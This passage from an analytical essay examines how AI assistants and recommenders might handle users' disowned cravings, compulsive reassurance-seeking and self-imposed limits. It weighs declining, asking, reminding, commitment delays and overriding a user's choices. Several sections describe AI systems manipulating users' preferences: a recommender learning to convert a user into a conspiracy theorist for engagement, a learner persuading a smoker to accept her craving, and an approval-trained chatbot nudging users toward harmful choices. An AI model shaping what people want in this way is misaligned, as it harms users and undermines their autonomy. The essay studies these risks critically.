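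Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026), in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, argue that chatbots remove the ordinary limits on this cycle. Relatives get tired of answering, and a therapist can ask them to stop, but a chatbot answers at once, every time, and a person can rephrase the question until the answer fits the exact worry. Someone who asks whether he could have caught HIV from a door handle may get a soothing reply that also lists the unlikely ways it could happen, which relieves him but makes him take the fear more seriously. Exposure treatment works by letting patients sit with discomfort, delay and uncertainty, which Zaboski and colleagues call therapeutic friction. A patient who attends every session could still undo that work by asking a chatbot for reassurance.

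Zaboski and colleagues, clinicians at Yale, offer hypotheses without patient data. They say no study has yet tested whether reassurance from AI weakens what patients learn in treatment. They also point out that companies change their products without notice, and that a chatbot that hedged more would give less false certainty. But hedging may not be enough, since people with OCD tend to ask more when an answer doesn't sound certain.

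The disownment test does poorly with reassurance seeking. According to *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?* (2017), sufferers and their families often regard reassurance as support. A compulsive hand-washer may hate her washing and still see nothing wrong with asking a chatbot whether her hands are clean. A learner that discounted only the cravings she disowned would answer every time she asked.

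Repetition is a better sign of compulsion. Answering someone's first question about a door handle is useful, but by the ninth version in an evening, the question probably has another purpose. Zaboski and colleagues propose measuring how often a patient returns to the same worry, and a chatbot that kept a record of its conversations could count this too. They don't recommend withholding every answer, because that isn't best either.

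### From the weight to the action

The learner can use a craving weight to work out what a cigarette is worth to Mara, but not what to do when she adds cigarettes to the list herself. The learner has milder options than refusing.

| Response | What the learner does | What Mara can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Decline to feed | Never suggests or restocks cigarettes | Add them herself |
| Ask | Asks her on a calm morning whether she wants them this week | Say yes |
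| Remind | Mentions the quitting programme when she adds them | Add them anyway |
| Help her bind herself | Holds cigarette orders for a day, because she told it to | Wait a day, or change the rule beforehand |
| Override | Strikes them off the list | Go to the shop |

With a weight of 0.5, cigarettes are worth −0.5 to Mara on a typical evening. If refusing her request would cause her 0.8 in annoyance and loss of control, the learner should fill an order that she places herself, because refusing would harm her more than the cigarettes would. Declining to restock cigarettes that she has not asked for causes none of that annoyance or loss of control, so with the same weight the learner should leave them off by default.

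Asking her also has a small value. If the learner is 90 per cent sure that she disowns the craving, there is a 10 per cent chance that she is content with it and that the cigarettes are worth +1 to her. A truthful answer would let the learner buy them only if she is content with the craving, which is worth 0.1 on average. That would justify an occasional question but probably not a weekly one.

The paternalism objection is partly about error, since the learner may be wrong about Mara and a mistaken rule would affect everyone the learner serves. But the objection would remain even if the learner were always right. Most people think an adult may make such decisions for herself, including bad ones, and that a helper who overrules her wrongs her even when she ends up healthier. When Alice, in Carroll and colleagues' example, asks for fast food after all, one consideration in favor of giving it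 to her is the autonomy of her present self.

This objection is strong against overriding a craving but weaker against declining to feed it. A recommender has to rank something first, and ranking by clicks is no more neutral than ranking by stated ideals. The learner still steers Mara by leaving cigarettes off, and she can't object to a default she doesn't know about, so it should tell her what it is doing and why.

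Helping her set limits on herself answers the objection best, because she chooses the restriction. It is hard to decide how strict the limits should be. Allcott and colleagues point out that people may regret and abandon a limit they can never relax, while a limit they can lift with one tap barely restrains them. In their experiment, some participants could override a limit immediately, others had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and others could not override it at all.

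A delay works if temptation fades quickly. Present-biased Mara values a cigarette at +1 in the moment but at −0.5 when the pleasure comes later. If she has to wait long enough that the pleasure counts as later, she can decide for herself that she doesn't want it. A delay would also suit the man with the door handle, because it gives his anxiety time to fall without an answer, as his treatment requires.

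Commitment devices don't help people who see no problem with their use. Allcott and colleagues found that participants consistently underestimated their future use, and they suspect that adolescents may not yet have settled views about how much social media is good for them. For such people, they suggest that platforms either regularly prompt users to consider limits or set default limits that users can turn off. Australia went further and barred under-16s from the major platforms, which overrides the choices of a whole age group. Allcott and colleagues think it is unclear whether no use is better than unregulated use.

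They also suggest a test for which design features deserve regulation. A feature is addictive if users would choose in advance not to have it, even though they use it when it is there. A feature that makes people want to allow themselves more time is merely entertaining. This test is close to the disownment test, but it applies to the product, so a regulator could use it without judging anyone's character. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages, so courts may soon need this distinction.

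### Producing the endorsement

Asking Mara and helping her bind herself both rely on her attitude to the craving. A system that talks to her every day may be able to change that attitude.

Carroll and colleagues use the example of Bob to show how a recommender can have an incentive to change what a user wants. Suppose the system scores each day by how Bob feels that day about what it shows him. The first conspiracy video scores −100, because he doesn't want it. It also makes him a conspiracy theorist, so every later video scores +100. Over any period longer than two days, the best policy is to convert him. The recommender can arrive at this policy without any aim to deceive, just by adding up his reactions as they come, which is roughly what recommenders trained on engagement do.

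The same arithmetic applies to a learner that discounts disowned cravings. While Mara disowns hers, the learner leaves cigarettes off the list and scores 0 each evening. If it persuaded her to stop minding the craving, the craving's weight would rise from 0.5 to 1, and each evening with a cigarette would score +1. Within a week, those evenings would outweigh a conversation that upset her by as much as 5. Afterwards she would sincerely say that she was happy to smoke, so a learner that checked for her consent would find it. A learner that scored itself by how often she approved of its refusals would instead have an incentive to make her ashamed of more of what she enjoys.

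Designers might try to avoid this by judging everything by the person's initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues object that this locks those preferences in. They imagine a therapy chatbot built around the initial preferences of Charlie, who endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns even if he was bound to question them later. Similarly, a learner that relied on the initial preferences of the man whose church had taught him to be ashamed of his attraction to men would keep discounting his wish for a partner after the shame had gone.

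In "AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions", Carroll et al. compare eight ways of defining alignment when preferences can change. Each definition either allows influence that people would not want or is so cautious that the AI's best action in many settings is to do nothing. They remain cautiously hopeful, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change even without a theory of how to do it.

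This worry has some experimental support. In trials by Kirk and colleagues, four weeks of short conversations changed people's estimates of how likely they were to seek AI companionship. Williams and colleagues found that ordinary training on approval led a chatbot to nudge simulated users towards harmful choices, although nobody had told it to.

Armstrong's suggested safeguard, to rely on evidence that the AI could not have affected, would help at the start. The learner could decide how much weight to give Mara's craving from what she said and did before she began using the learner. A later change of mind is harder to handle, because nobody can tell from Mara's case alone whether the learner caused it. A company with many users who smoke could test for this influence with Kirk and colleagues' method, randomly assigning which users' assistants ever discuss smoking with them. If the smokers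 who had those conversations came to accept their cravings more often than the others, the company would know that its assistants had caused some of the acceptance, and the learner should not count that acceptance as permission.
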